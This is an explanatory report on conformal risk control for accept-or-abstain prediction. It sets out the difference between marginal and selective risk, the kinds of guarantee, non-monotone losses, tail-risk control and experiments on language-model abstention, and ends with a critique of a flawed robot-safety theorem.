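# Conformal risk control for accept-or-abstain decisions, including time series and distribution shift

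## What is an accept-or-abstain rule, and what can be promised about it?

An accept-or-abstain rule decides, case by case, whether to use a predictive model's output or withhold it and pass the case on, for example to a clerk, a doctor or a slower but better model. Such rules go back to the 1950s, when engineers building machines to read the printed characters on bank checks needed a way to set doubtful ones aside. Engineers called this a reject option; machine-learning researchers now mostly call it selective classification or selective prediction. Conformal risk control, which dates from 2022, is one way to set the rule. It uses past cases with known answers to pick a cut-off that keeps the average of a chosen error measure at or below a target, and what this guarantees depends heavily on what the average is taken over.

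An accept-or-abstain rule works with any model that turns an input into an output, and it does not change the model. A score estimates how risky each output is without using the true label, and here a lower score means a safer case. The rule accepts a case if its score is at or below a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. A loss measures how bad an output is on a bounded scale, most simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. To choose τ, the user needs a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used to train the model.

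Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, built such a rule for a language model that answers factual questions. They sampled several answers to the same question and had the model judge which of them agreed. If too few agreed with the leading answer, the system abstained. The loss was 1 when the system gave an answer that did not match the reference answer, and 0 when it was right or abstained. (Their score is higher for safer cases, so it has to be negated to match the convention used here.) They point out that the score can miss errors, because a model that is completely sure of a wrong answer will repeat it every time. The guarantees that follow hold even when the score is poor, but the threshold then has to reject many good answers to keep out the bad ones.

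### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Its base risk μ, the average loss if every answer were accepted, is 20%. A threshold accepts 400 of the answers, of which 20 are wrong, so the acceptance rate is 40%. The selective risk, the average loss among accepted answers, is 20 in 400, or 5%. The marginal accepted risk is the average loss over all 1,000 questions, counting each abstention as a loss of zero. It is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

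In symbols, with L for the loss and s(X) for the score of a case X:

- acceptance rate = P(s(X) ≤ τ)
- marginal accepted risk = E[L · 1{s(X) ≤ τ}], where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 for an accepted case and 0 otherwise
- selective risk = marginal accepted risk ÷ acceptance rate

Dividing 2% by 40% gives the 5% again. A system can therefore meet a 2% target on one measure and miss it badly on the other.

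Moving the threshold changes all three numbers. The other rows below are invented for the example, but they show the usual pattern when the score is reasonably good.

| Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Marginal accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 20 | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| 700 | 77 | 70% | 11% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

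El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied this trade-off between risk and acceptance in its own right. They wanted a user to be able to set an error limit, say 2%, and get the classifier that meets it while accepting as many cases as possible. Their theorems concern an idealised setting where labels contain no noise and some rule among the learner's candidates classifies everything correctly. If the list of candidate rules is finite, a learner can guarantee zero errors by answering only where all candidates that fit the training data agree, and the share of cases it must refuse shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number m of training cases grows. But with infinitely many candidates, as for linear classifiers, there are distributions on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must refuse every case, even in this idealised setting.

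El-Yaniv and Wiener call the share of accepted cases "coverage", and most work on selective prediction follows them. In conformal prediction, a method outputs a set of possible labels, and "coverage" is the probability that the set contains the true one (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). A method with 90% coverage in this second sense might accept every case or hardly any. In this report, "coverage" always has the prediction-set meaning, and the share of accepted cases is called the acceptance rate.

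### If the probabilities were known

The figures in the table are counts from one sample. If the user picked the threshold because it gave 5% on these questions, the 5% is probably a little optimistic, and results on the next thousand may be worse. Knowing the true probability of each label for each input would avoid this problem and make a calibration set unnecessary.

C. K. Chow worked out this case in 1957 for machines that read characters, and returned to it in 1970. Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of c, somewhere in between. If the most probable label has probability m, accepting it has an expected loss of 1 − m, and rejecting it has a loss of c. Expected loss is therefore lowest if we accept exactly when m is at least 1 − c. For other losses, c is the extra loss of a rejection over a correct answer, divided by the extra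 loss of an error over a correct answer. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

The rule can be applied without knowing the exact class probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that one class has a probability above 0.8, because the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

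Chow's 1970 paper adds two results that bear on the price of abstaining. The number c is also the rate of exchange at the margin: a small rise in the rejection rate lowers the error rate by c times that rise. At c = 0.2 it takes about five further rejections to remove one error, and at c = 0.05 it takes about twenty, most of them answers that were right. The other result is a bound. Each accepted case has an error probability of at most c, so the selective risk is at most c as well. (Chow's own "error rate" divides by all cases, which makes it the marginal accepted risk.)

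Most users face two problems in applying Chow's rule. First, many cannot assign a cost to an abstention, though they can say what error rate they would tolerate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents both the cost-based formulation and one that suits these users better, which is to accept as many cases as possible while keeping the selective risk below a target α. The second problem is more serious. A trained model supplies only estimates of the probabilities, and when these are inaccurate, Chow's rule loses both its optimality and its bound.

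### Exchangeability in place of known probabilities

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, does not need the probabilities. Its best-known version needs only a ranking of prediction errors. With 99 calibration cases, for example, we measure how far the model's prediction fell from the truth in each case and find the 95th smallest distance. We then draw an interval that extends that far on either side of the prediction for a new case. If the new case is of the same kind as the other 99, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking (leaving ties aside). It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the smallest 95, in which case the interval contains the truth. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though the intervals will then be wide.

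Here, "of a kind with" means exchangeable with. Random quantities are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) puts this definition at the centre of the subject. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. For example, when balls are drawn from an urn without replacement, drawing a red ball makes the next ball less likely to be red, yet every order of a given set of colours is equally probable.

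For the question-answering model, exchangeability holds if someone draws 1,001 questions at random from one pool, uses 1,000 for calibration and treats the last as the new case, because any of them was equally likely to be last. Daily electricity demand is not exchangeable, because hot days tend to follow hot days and demand changes with the seasons. Shuffling the days would destroy these patterns, and we can learn little about August by calibrating on spring.

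The mix of questions can also change between calibration and use, even when no time series is involved. For example, the calibration questions may be half easy and half hard, while users mostly ask hard ones. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, simulated a moderate change of this kind on multiple-choice questions. A single threshold for all questions then exceeded the error limit in at least one group in 47% of their resampled trials. This measure is stricter than an overall average, so 47% is not the failure rate of the overall guarantee.

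### Four kinds of guarantee

A statement like "the error rate is at most 5%" can mean quite different things, depending on which error rate it refers to, what is treated as random, and over what period it holds.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved the guarantee in expectation in *Conformal Risk Control*. It averages over the draws of both the calibration set and the new case. If many teams each collected their own calibration set and set their own threshold, their average loss would be at most α, but any one team's loss could be higher. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of 0.1 for the share of polyp pixels missed and split the data at random 1,000 times. The mean risk was 0.0987 and the standard deviation 0.0114. With a mean so close to the target and a spread that size, many of the splits must have had a risk above 0.1, which the guarantee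 permits.

Most organisations calibrate once and keep the resulting threshold, so they may prefer a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ over the calibration set. Under this guarantee, the threshold has a true risk of at most α unless the calibration cases happened to be too easy, which has probability δ.

The stronger statement is harder to guarantee. Applying Markov's inequality to the guarantee in expectation gives only a weak version of it. As Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note, this only limits to δ the chance that the risk reaches α/δ. With a 2% target and δ = 10%, α/δ is 20%, which is the model's error rate without abstention in the thousand-question example. A more direct method is to add a safety margin to the error rate observed in calibration. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration cases. For n = 1,000 and δ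 = 10%, that is about 3.4 percentage points, more than the whole 2% target, whereas the corresponding margin for the guarantee in expectation is about 0.1 points. Sharper bounds exist for rare errors, but they do not eliminate the gap between the two kinds of guarantee.

Specialists also confuse these guarantees. Salem and colleagues say that conformal risk control bounds selective risk with probability 1 − δ. But the theorem gives a bound in expectation, and when Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply it to abstention, it bounds the marginal accepted risk rather than the selective risk.

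Other guarantees suit a system that handles cases one at a time and learns the true label after each. One is that the long-run average loss will settle at or below the target, though the average loss may well exceed it in some weeks. Shafer and Vovk obtain a result of this type for prediction sets. When the cases are exchangeable, their method's successive errors are independent even though each prediction reuses all the earlier data, so a 95% method is right about 95% of the time over one long run.

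Under the most demanding kind of guarantee, the bound holds at every point in the stream simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, however often users check it and whenever they decide to stop. An ordinary 1 − δ guarantee does not cover repeated checks. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 64%. Checks on the same growing record overlap, which lowers this chance, but it stays well above 5%.

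None of these guarantees applies to a single case. Shafer and Vovk explain this in terms of betting. Before any data arrive, 19 to 1 are fair odds that a 95% prediction set will contain the truth, but the person who offered those odds may want to withdraw them after seeing the set. The method sometimes returns an empty set, which cannot contain the truth, even though the 95% is still correct for the procedure as a whole.

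The same applies to an accepted answer. In the table above, the 200 safest answers contain 4 errors and the next 200 contain 16, so accepted answers fail 5% of the time overall, but the 200 nearest the threshold fail 8% of the time. Chow's rule could bound the error probability of each accepted case only because Chow assumed the true probabilities were known.

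## How does conformal risk control work?

The interval built from 99 prediction errors is an example of split conformal prediction, in which the user splits the labelled data into a training part and a calibration part. With n calibration cases, the cut-off is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest distance between prediction and truth, and the resulting prediction set misses the true label with probability at most α.

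Counting misses is a crude way to measure error because it treats small and large errors alike. If a photograph shows ten objects, a list that names nine of them counts as a miss, and so does a list that names none. Angelopoulos and colleagues replaced the probability of a miss with the expected value of a loss that the user chooses. For the photograph, the loss could be the share of objects left out, which is 0.1 for the first list and 1 for the second.

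The method needs a single adjustable setting, λ, that makes the output more cautious as it rises. Suppose the model gives every possible object a probability, and the output lists those with a probability of at least 1 − λ. Raising λ makes the list longer, and a longer list cannot leave out more of the objects in the photograph. The loss is therefore monotone, meaning that it can only fall or stay the same as λ rises. (An accept-or-abstain rule becomes more cautious as its threshold τ falls, so there λ would be −τ.)

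The loss also needs a known upper limit B, which is usually 1. Writing Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on the i-th calibration case, conformal risk control picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no setting passes, the user takes the most cautious one. The new case's loss is not yet known, so the formula uses B, the largest possible loss, in its place.

Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a correct output has a loss of 0, and the target error rate is 5%. With 199 calibration cases, conformal risk control allows at most nine errors, because (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 0.05. A rule that only required an observed error rate of at most 5% would also allow nine, since 10/199 is slightly above 5%. With 200 calibration cases, that rule would allow ten errors, while conformal risk control would still allow only nine.

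B also sets a minimum size for the calibration set, because B/(n+1) alone must not exceed α. With B = 1, a 5% target requires at least 19 calibration cases and a 1% target at least 99. With fewer cases, the procedure always returns the most cautious setting.

When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as in split conformal prediction. For n = 199 and α = 0.05, the conformal cut-off is the 190th smallest distance, so nine calibration cases fall outside it.

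### Why the bound holds

The proof compares the rule with an ideal rule that nobody could use, because it needs the new case's true label. With 199 calibration cases and one new case, the ideal rule picks the smallest λ at which the average of all 200 losses is at most 5%. If each loss is 0 or 1, that means at most ten errors.

The ideal rule's λ depends on the 200 cases but not on their order. Because the cases are exchangeable, if we know them but not their order, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 200. The expected loss on the new case is therefore the average of the 200 losses, which is at most 5%.

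The real rule is always at least as strict as the ideal one, because it uses the limit B in place of the new case's actual loss, which cannot exceed B. Any λ that passes the real test therefore passes the ideal one too. In the example, the real rule always allows nine errors among the 199 calibration cases, while the ideal rule allows nine if the new case is an error and ten if it is not.

The last step of the proof uses monotonicity. The real rule is at least as cautious as the ideal one, and because the loss is monotone, extra caution cannot raise it. The new case's expected loss is therefore also at most α under the real rule.

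At the most cautious setting, the loss must never exceed α, so that there is always a safe setting to fall back on. The loss must also be right-continuous, meaning that its value at any jump is the value just after it. Otherwise, the λ at the edge of the passing range might not itself pass.

### How close the rule comes to its target

Always choosing the most cautious setting would satisfy the same upper bound, so it also matters how close the method's expected loss comes to α. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, under some further conditions, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1). With 199 cases, B = 1 and a 5% target, the expected loss is therefore between 4% and 5%.

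The lower bound requires non-negative losses and independent cases from one distribution. It also requires that, at any fixed value of λ, the probability that a case's loss jumps there is zero. This condition fails if, for example, a model reports its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points. Many cases then cross the cut-off together, and the user may have to stop well below the target because the next step would add 30 errors at once. The factor of 2 in the bound cannot be reduced for monotone losses in general, though for prediction sets the gap is at most 1/(n+1).

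Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks, each with 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases. B was 1 in all four tasks. The lower bounds in the table come from the formula above.

| Task | Loss | n | Target | Lower bound | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gut polyp images | share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0980 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
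| Everyday photographs (MS COCO) | share of objects missed | 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Image classes arranged in a tree (ImageNet) | distance from the true class | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Questions answered from Wikipedia | lack of word overlap with a correct answer | 2,500 | 0.3 | 0.2992 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

All four means fall in the narrow range that the theory predicts, although the lower bound is only approximate here because splits of a finite pool are exchangeable but not quite independent. This is good evidence that the method keeps the average risk close to the allowed limit at these sample sizes. The experiment doesn't test how the method performs on data from elsewhere, such as a hospital with different cameras, because random splits make the cases exchangeable by design.

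### Losses that can rise again

Many useful error measures are not monotone. Suppose a doctor wants to limit the share of marked pixels that are not polyp. Marking fewer pixels removes some false ones but also some true ones, so the share can rise or fall. The selective risk of an accept-or-abstain rule is not monotone either. The last step of the proof fails for such losses because a more cautious setting may increase the loss.

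The expected loss can reach any level below B. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes that the rule "can fail arbitrarily badly", and the counterexample from 2022 shows how. For example, a list might contain settings that each err on half of all cases, independently of one another, followed by one safe setting that never errs. With 19 calibration cases and a 20% target, a setting passes if it makes at most three errors. Each bad setting has about a 0.2% chance of passing by luck.

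With ten bad settings, the rule almost always reaches the safe one, and the expected loss is about 1%. With 1,000, there is an 89% chance that at least one passes by luck, in which case the rule picks a setting that errs half the time. The expected loss is then about 45%, more than twice the target. With enough bad settings that err on 99% of cases, the expected loss comes close to 99%.

A monotone loss rules this out, because if one setting passes, every more cautious setting passes too. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this is why the search can start at the least cautious setting and stop at the first one that passes.

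*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives the expected loss in the counterexample as p(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ), where p is the error rate of the bad settings, q is each one's chance of passing by luck, and m is their number. Because q shrinks exponentially as the calibration set grows, the danger depends on how many settings the user tries relative to the size of that set.

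They also prove a bound for any loss between 0 and B when the user chooses from a fixed list of m settings. The expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount on the order of √(log m / n), which the user can subtract from the target in advance. The cases must be independent, and the most cautious setting must have an expected loss no higher than the target (after any subtraction). With m = 100 and B = 1, the possible excess is 5.6 percentage points for n = 1,000 cases and 1.8 for 10,000, compared with zero for a monotone loss.

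An older remedy is to "monotonize" the loss. For each case, we replace the loss at λ with the worst loss at λ or any more cautious setting. The new loss is monotone and never smaller than the original, so a bound on it also bounds the original. But a high loss at one very cautious setting makes the new loss at least that high at every less cautious setting.

Aldirawi and colleagues measured this drawback in a test of object detection in photographs. Their loss combined the share of objects missed with a penalty for listing more than three detections. With 2,500 calibration cases and a target of 0.33, monotonizing raised the mean number of detections from 5.1 to 12.6. It also cut the share of random splits with a loss above the target from about 48% to 2%. However, the standard rule's mean loss was already close to the target, so a user who only needed to control the average would have gained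 little from the longer lists.

Subtracting the excess from the target in advance gave 8.7 detections, with about 1% of splits above the original target, though Aldirawi and colleagues did not establish that the most cautious setting met the reduced target. A less conservative form of monotonizing applies the worst-value step to the average loss curve instead of to each case's curve. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved only that it works in the limit of a very large calibration set. Angelopoulos's 2026 paper instead corrects for how much one case can change the chosen setting.

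### Tail risk, and training for the rule

The same average loss can come from many small losses or a few very large ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) could bound a quantile of the loss by scoring each outcome 1 if its loss exceeded a limit and 0 otherwise, but they left CVaR as an open problem. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) showed how to control it.

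If w is the share of outcomes that count as the tail, CVaR is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / w.

CVaR is the minimum over t of the expected value of t + max(L − t, 0)/w, so any fixed t gives an upper bound on it. For a fixed t, this expression is itself a loss, and it is monotone whenever L is. Applying the usual rule to this new loss therefore keeps the CVaR of the original loss at or below α. The user must choose t without looking at the calibration cases. A poor choice makes the rule more cautious but does not invalidate it.

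Dividing by w increases the number of calibration cases needed to control the tail. For the worst 5% of outcomes and an original loss of at most 1, the new loss can reach 20. If we use that maximum at every setting, a 10% target requires at least 199 calibration cases before the rule can choose anything but the most cautious setting, compared with nine for the same target on the mean.

Yeh and colleagues reduce this penalty by letting B vary with λ, since the largest possible loss is often smaller at cautious settings. In their battery-trading test, they set B so that no loss in the training and validation data exceeded it, but the guarantee also requires later losses to stay within it.

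*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to control tail risks such as CVaR with probability 1 − δ over the calibration set. The system generates several responses to a prompt, discards those that an automatic scorer rates as too toxic, and declines to answer if none remain. Human ratings of past responses determine the cut-off. The theorem holds in the limit of many calibration prompts, whereas the guarantee of Yeh and colleagues holds for any number of prompts, but only on average over calibration sets.

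The original method adjusts a model after training, which can make the model much less useful. In Yeh and colleagues' polyp experiment, when the target for missed polyp pixels was 1%, the model marked as many as 80% of healthy pixels as polyp. To address this, they developed conformal risk training, which includes the calibration step in training. The training program splits each batch of images in two, sets λ on one half and measures false positives on the other. For this loss, the chosen λ equals the model's output for one particular pixel, so the program can calculate how a change to the model would move λ and adjust the model to produce fewer false positives.

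After training, the user calibrates again on fresh cases, so the original guarantee still applies. Across targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the method reduced the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average while keeping the miss rate within its limit. In the battery task, with a limit on CVaR, it improved the combined measure of profit and battery use by 7.2% to 22.6%.

*ReCIRC* (2026) aims instead to bring the risk for individual inputs closer to α. It relies on estimated risk curves, but its guarantee for the overall average risk holds even if the estimates are poor.

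### Spending the unused budget

The original rule can be much stricter than necessary when the calibration set is small. With 50 cases and a 2% target, the calibration losses plus B can total at most 51 × 0.02 = 1.02. Since B is 1, the losses on all 50 cases can total at most 0.02.

Bai and Ramdas (2026) tested this in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, using photographs from 100 classes in 20 groups of five. The system could name a class, name a group, or give the uninformative answer "any of the 100". In one version of the task, every photograph had the same probabilities of receiving each kind of answer. The original rule had a mean loss of 0.04% against the 2% target, and its answers contained 99.5 classes on average. Letting B vary with λ raised the loss to 1.96% and reduced the average answer to 78 classes.

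When the system instead gave more specific answers to photographs it was more confident about, a varying B made no difference. Bai and Ramdas found another source of waste. They take any n + 1 cases with known labels, treat each in turn as the new case, calibrate on the others, and add up the n + 1 losses. They prove that a rule that ignores the order of its calibration cases is valid for all exchangeable data exactly when this total is at most (n + 1)α for every possible collection of cases, so any shortfall is unused risk budget.

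The recertification method divides the shortfall equally among the n + 1 cases and lets each loss rise by its share. The user does not know the new case's label, so the less cautious setting has to meet this limit for every possible new case.

In a small example from the paper, severe cases have a loss of 1 − λ and mild cases have half that loss. The target is an average loss of 50%, and both calibration cases are mild. The original rule sets λ to 1/2, and a varying B lowers it to 1/4. If the new case is severe, and λ is set for each case from the other two, the three losses are 0.75, 0.3 and 0.3. They add up to 1.35, which is 0.15 below the limit of 1.5, so each may rise by 0.05. Raising the severe loss from 0.75 to 0.8 lowers λ to 1/5. A mild new case would allow an even lower λ, but the new case could be severe, so λ is set to 1/5. Repeating the process brings λ down towards 1/8.

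The "e" in the title refers to e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim being tested is true, so a large value is evidence against the claim. Here each claim is that the calibration cases and the new case together form one particular collection. For any valid rule, the new case's loss divided by α is an e-value for that claim. If its expected value under the claim is below 1, Bai and Ramdas can enlarge it without losing validity, and the larger e-value allows a less cautious setting.

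The improved rule is no more cautious than the original on any calibration set. For convex losses on a continuous range of settings, repeating the improvement converges to a rule that no other valid rule of this kind can improve on without being more cautious on another calibration set.

In the confidence-based task, with 50 calibration cases and a 15% target, 500 rounds raised the mean loss from 14.21% to 14.95%. The average answer shrank from 10.77 classes to 8.92. The computation took about 140 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for the original rule. A single round was almost as fast as the original rule but gave only 10% to 26% of the full gain in specificity, depending on the task and target.

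These gains should be much smaller with larger calibration sets. When the lower bound α − 2B/(n+1) applies and B = 1, the original rule's risk is at most 0.05 percentage points below α with 4,000 calibration cases.

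## Does a risk bound over all cases protect the accepted ones?

Conformal risk control applies directly to an accept-or-abstain rule if an abstention counts as zero loss. Lowering the threshold can turn an acceptance into an abstention but never the reverse, so the loss is monotone in the threshold. The usual calibration therefore keeps the average loss over all cases, called the marginal accepted risk, at or below α.

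The earlier example, with 199 calibration cases and a 5% target, allowed at most nine errors. To apply that limit here, the user sorts the wrong outputs by score and sets the threshold just below the tenth score. If there are fewer than ten wrong outputs, the rule accepts everything.

This count doesn't include correct outputs, so the limit is the same whether the rule accepts 180 of the 199 cases or only 60. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is 5% with 180 accepted and 15% with 60. If a very bad score ranked ten wrong outputs ahead of all the others, the rule would accept nine cases, all with wrong outputs, and still meet its 5% target.

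The marginal accepted risk is the selective risk times the acceptance rate, so a bound of α on the marginal accepted risk limits the selective risk only to α divided by the acceptance rate. With a 5% target, this limit is 6.25% if the rule accepts 80% of cases and 16.7% if it accepts 30%. If the rule accepts 5% of cases, the limit is 100%, so the bound does not protect the accepted cases.

### Why the selective risk can move either way

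Suppose a model's outputs on five cases, ordered by score from safest to riskiest, are right, wrong, right, right and wrong. Raising the threshold accepts them one at a time.

| Cases accepted | Latest case | Marginal accepted risk | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | wrong | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | right | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | right | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | wrong | 40% | 40% |

The marginal accepted risk never falls as the threshold rises. The selective risk can rise or fall, depending on whether the newly accepted cases are worse or better than the average of those already accepted. If the score ranked cases perfectly by their probability of error, the true selective risk would never fall as the threshold rose, although estimates from a small sample would still fluctuate.

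This makes it harder to search for a threshold. If the limit on the selective risk is 30%, accepting one or four cases would meet it, but accepting two or three would not. A binary search would start in the middle, find a risk of 33%, move to stricter thresholds and accept one case instead of four. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier selective-risk method that used such a search.

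### Which target suits which use

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends the marginal target for a fixed risk budget. If the marginal accepted risk is at most α, the expected total loss over m cases is at most αm, however many of them the system accepts. An office that can correct 50 mistakes in every 1,000 letters could set a 5% target. The expected number of mistakes would then be at most 50 per 1,000 letters, whether the system automated 900 of them or 200.

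The selective target suits users who want the accepted cases themselves to meet a standard, because it allows fewer errors when the system accepts fewer cases. This matters most to people who see only the accepted outputs, such as a doctor reading the reports a system releases.

One of Bai and Jin's examples shows how much the marginal and selective targets can differ. A model ranks the possible diseases for each patient, and clinicians test for them in that order until they find the right one. The loss is the share of the list they test. Suppose there are 20 diseases, 100 patients and a target of 10%. The marginal target allows 200 tests in total, so if the system accepts only ten patients, each could need all 20. The selective target allows an average of two tests per accepted patient. Bai and Jin consider the selective target more sensible here because the model is meant to save work compared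 with the ordinary procedure.

### Conformal abstention in a language model

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues were apparently the first to apply conformal risk control to abstention by language models. They tested it on Google's Gemini Pro with two question sets: TriviaQA, which has short factual answers, and Temporal Sequences, in which the model must work out when a person could have visited a place. The score in the table is the expected number of sampled answers, out of ten, that agreed with the model's most likely answer.

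These results are for the largest calibration sets, of 800 and 3,200 questions. The last column is the average error rate over all questions divided by the average acceptance rate.

| Questions | Target | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Acceptance rate | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | 14.2% | 88.5% | 16.0% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 7.1% | 34.7% | 20.5% |
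| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 3.5% | 66.9% | 5.2% |

All four marginal risks are below their targets. The gaps are larger than we would expect from the theory, probably because the test questions happened to be easier than the calibration questions.

On TriviaQA, halving the target halved the errors over all questions but did not make the accepted answers more reliable. Under the stricter target, the system answered about a third of the questions and got 20.5% of those wrong, compared with 16% under the looser target. That is close to the error rate with no abstention, since another calibration method in the same experiments answered 97.6% of the questions and was wrong on 19.5% of the total. The system met the stricter target by answering less often, without choosing better questions to answer. The test set had only 200 questions, so the rise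 in the error rate could be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

This is also a problem for the remedy of lowering the target α until α divided by the acceptance rate is small enough, because the acceptance rate may fall faster than α. Whether it does depends on the score. With the answer's log-probability as the score, the system answered 46% of the TriviaQA questions at the 10% target and got about 14% of those wrong. On Temporal Sequences, the agreement score did separate good answers from bad ones, and the stricter target lowered the selective risk from 9.3% to 5.2%.

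The guarantee also depends on how the experimenters identify errors. For Temporal Sequences, a language model judged whether each answer matched the reference. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and calculated that the measured error rate could be up to five percentage points too low on average. With a 5% target, the true rate could therefore be as high as 10%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also use monotonicity to turn the guarantee in expectation into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, provided the cases are independent. For δ = 5%, the user splits the calibration set into three parts, finds a threshold from each and keeps the most cautious one. By Markov's inequality, each threshold has at most a 37% chance of a marginal risk above 2.72α. The most cautious threshold has a risk above that level only if all three do, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However,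 a user who wants a limit of α must aim for α/2.72. The researchers left this method out of their experiments because it would abstain too often.

### Tail-CRC

Sampling ten extra answers to every question takes a lot of compute. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) developed Tail-CRC, which gets both the answer and its score from one run of the model. It is for models that must finish within a fixed number of tokens (word fragments). Each problem ends with a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and only a wrong answer incurs a loss.

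Tail-CRC computes its score from each token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token. The score is the average surprise of the most surprising 10% of tokens in the passage that follows the model's private reasoning. Adding up the surprise of every token would penalise long answers, and scoring only the final result would miss uncertainty in the explanation.

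Before calibration, Chen and Li trained the model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They chose not to penalise wrong answers at this stage. If a wrong answer scores −1 and running out of tokens scores 0, giving no answer scores better on average whenever fewer than half of the model's answers to a problem are right. On the DAPO set of mathematics problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, such a penalty reduced wrong answers from 18.9% to 10.2% of all problems, but also reduced correct ones from 41.4% to 29.4%. After both models went through the same calibration, correct answers exceeded wrong ones by 26.8 percentage points without the penalty and by 19.6 with it.

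The main target was a marginal accepted risk of 6.5%. With 300 calibration problems, this target allows 18 wrong answers, and the expected risk is at most 19/301, or 6.3%. The next table gives results for a limit of 8,192 tokens. Its last column is again the number of wrong answers divided by the number submitted.

| Problems | Model | Wrong before filtering | Wrong after | Correct after | Wrong among submitted |
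|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO mathematics | Qwen3.5-4B | 6.3% | 6.3% | 57.6% | 9.9% |
| DAPO mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 26.4% | 5.9% | 39.1% | 13.1% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | Qwen3-8B | 41.8% | 6.5% | 18.0% | 26.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 4.8% | 54.7% | 8.1% |

With the same 6.5% target, selective risk ranged from 8% to 27%. In the first row, the filter rejected nothing because the model already made few enough errors. On the olympiad problems, it removed most of the wrong answers and more than half of the correct ones, but about a quarter of the submitted answers were still wrong. Chen and Li state that their guarantee differs from a bound on errors among submitted answers.

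The results were consistent with the marginal guarantee. The test error rate was within the target in 28 of 36 combinations of model, token limit and target, and a guarantee in expectation allows some misses. Chen and Li also split the Omni-MATH problems at random 2,000 times for the larger model at the shorter token limit. The mean error rate across these splits was 6.31%, almost exactly the theoretical limit, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

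### A conditional claim that does not follow

In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) claim to bound the selective risk with essentially the same calibration. Their system decides whether a simulated robot arm should make a movement. A model proposes several movements based on camera images and an instruction, and a scorer picks the best. A small trained network then predicts whether that movement would be unsafe, mainly by using too much force. The robot acts if the network's score is at or below a threshold.

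For n calibration decisions, the threshold must satisfy

(number of decisions that are both accepted and unsafe) / n ≤ α − 1/(n + 1).

The denominator counts all decisions, including abstentions, yet the paper's theorem is that P(unsafe | executed) ≤ α, which concerns only executed actions. The published formula also selects the smallest threshold that passes, which would stop the robot from ever acting. The results make sense only if the experiments used the largest threshold that passes.

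The proof first shows, correctly, that the calibration decisions and the new one are exchangeable once the network is trained. It then uses the standard argument for conformal risk control, which gives P(unsafe and executed) ≤ α. The next line applies the same limit to P(unsafe | executed) with no intermediate step. This conditional probability equals P(unsafe and executed) divided by P(executed), so the proof supports only a limit of α/P(executed).

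The theorem is false. Suppose half of all proposed actions are unsafe and the score is a random number unrelated to safety. This example satisfies every assumption of the theorem. With a 5% target and a large calibration set, the robot carries out about 10% of the actions, and half of those are unsafe. The marginal accepted risk is 5%, as intended, but the selective risk is 50%. Singh and colleagues write later in the paper that their single threshold bounds the marginal rate.

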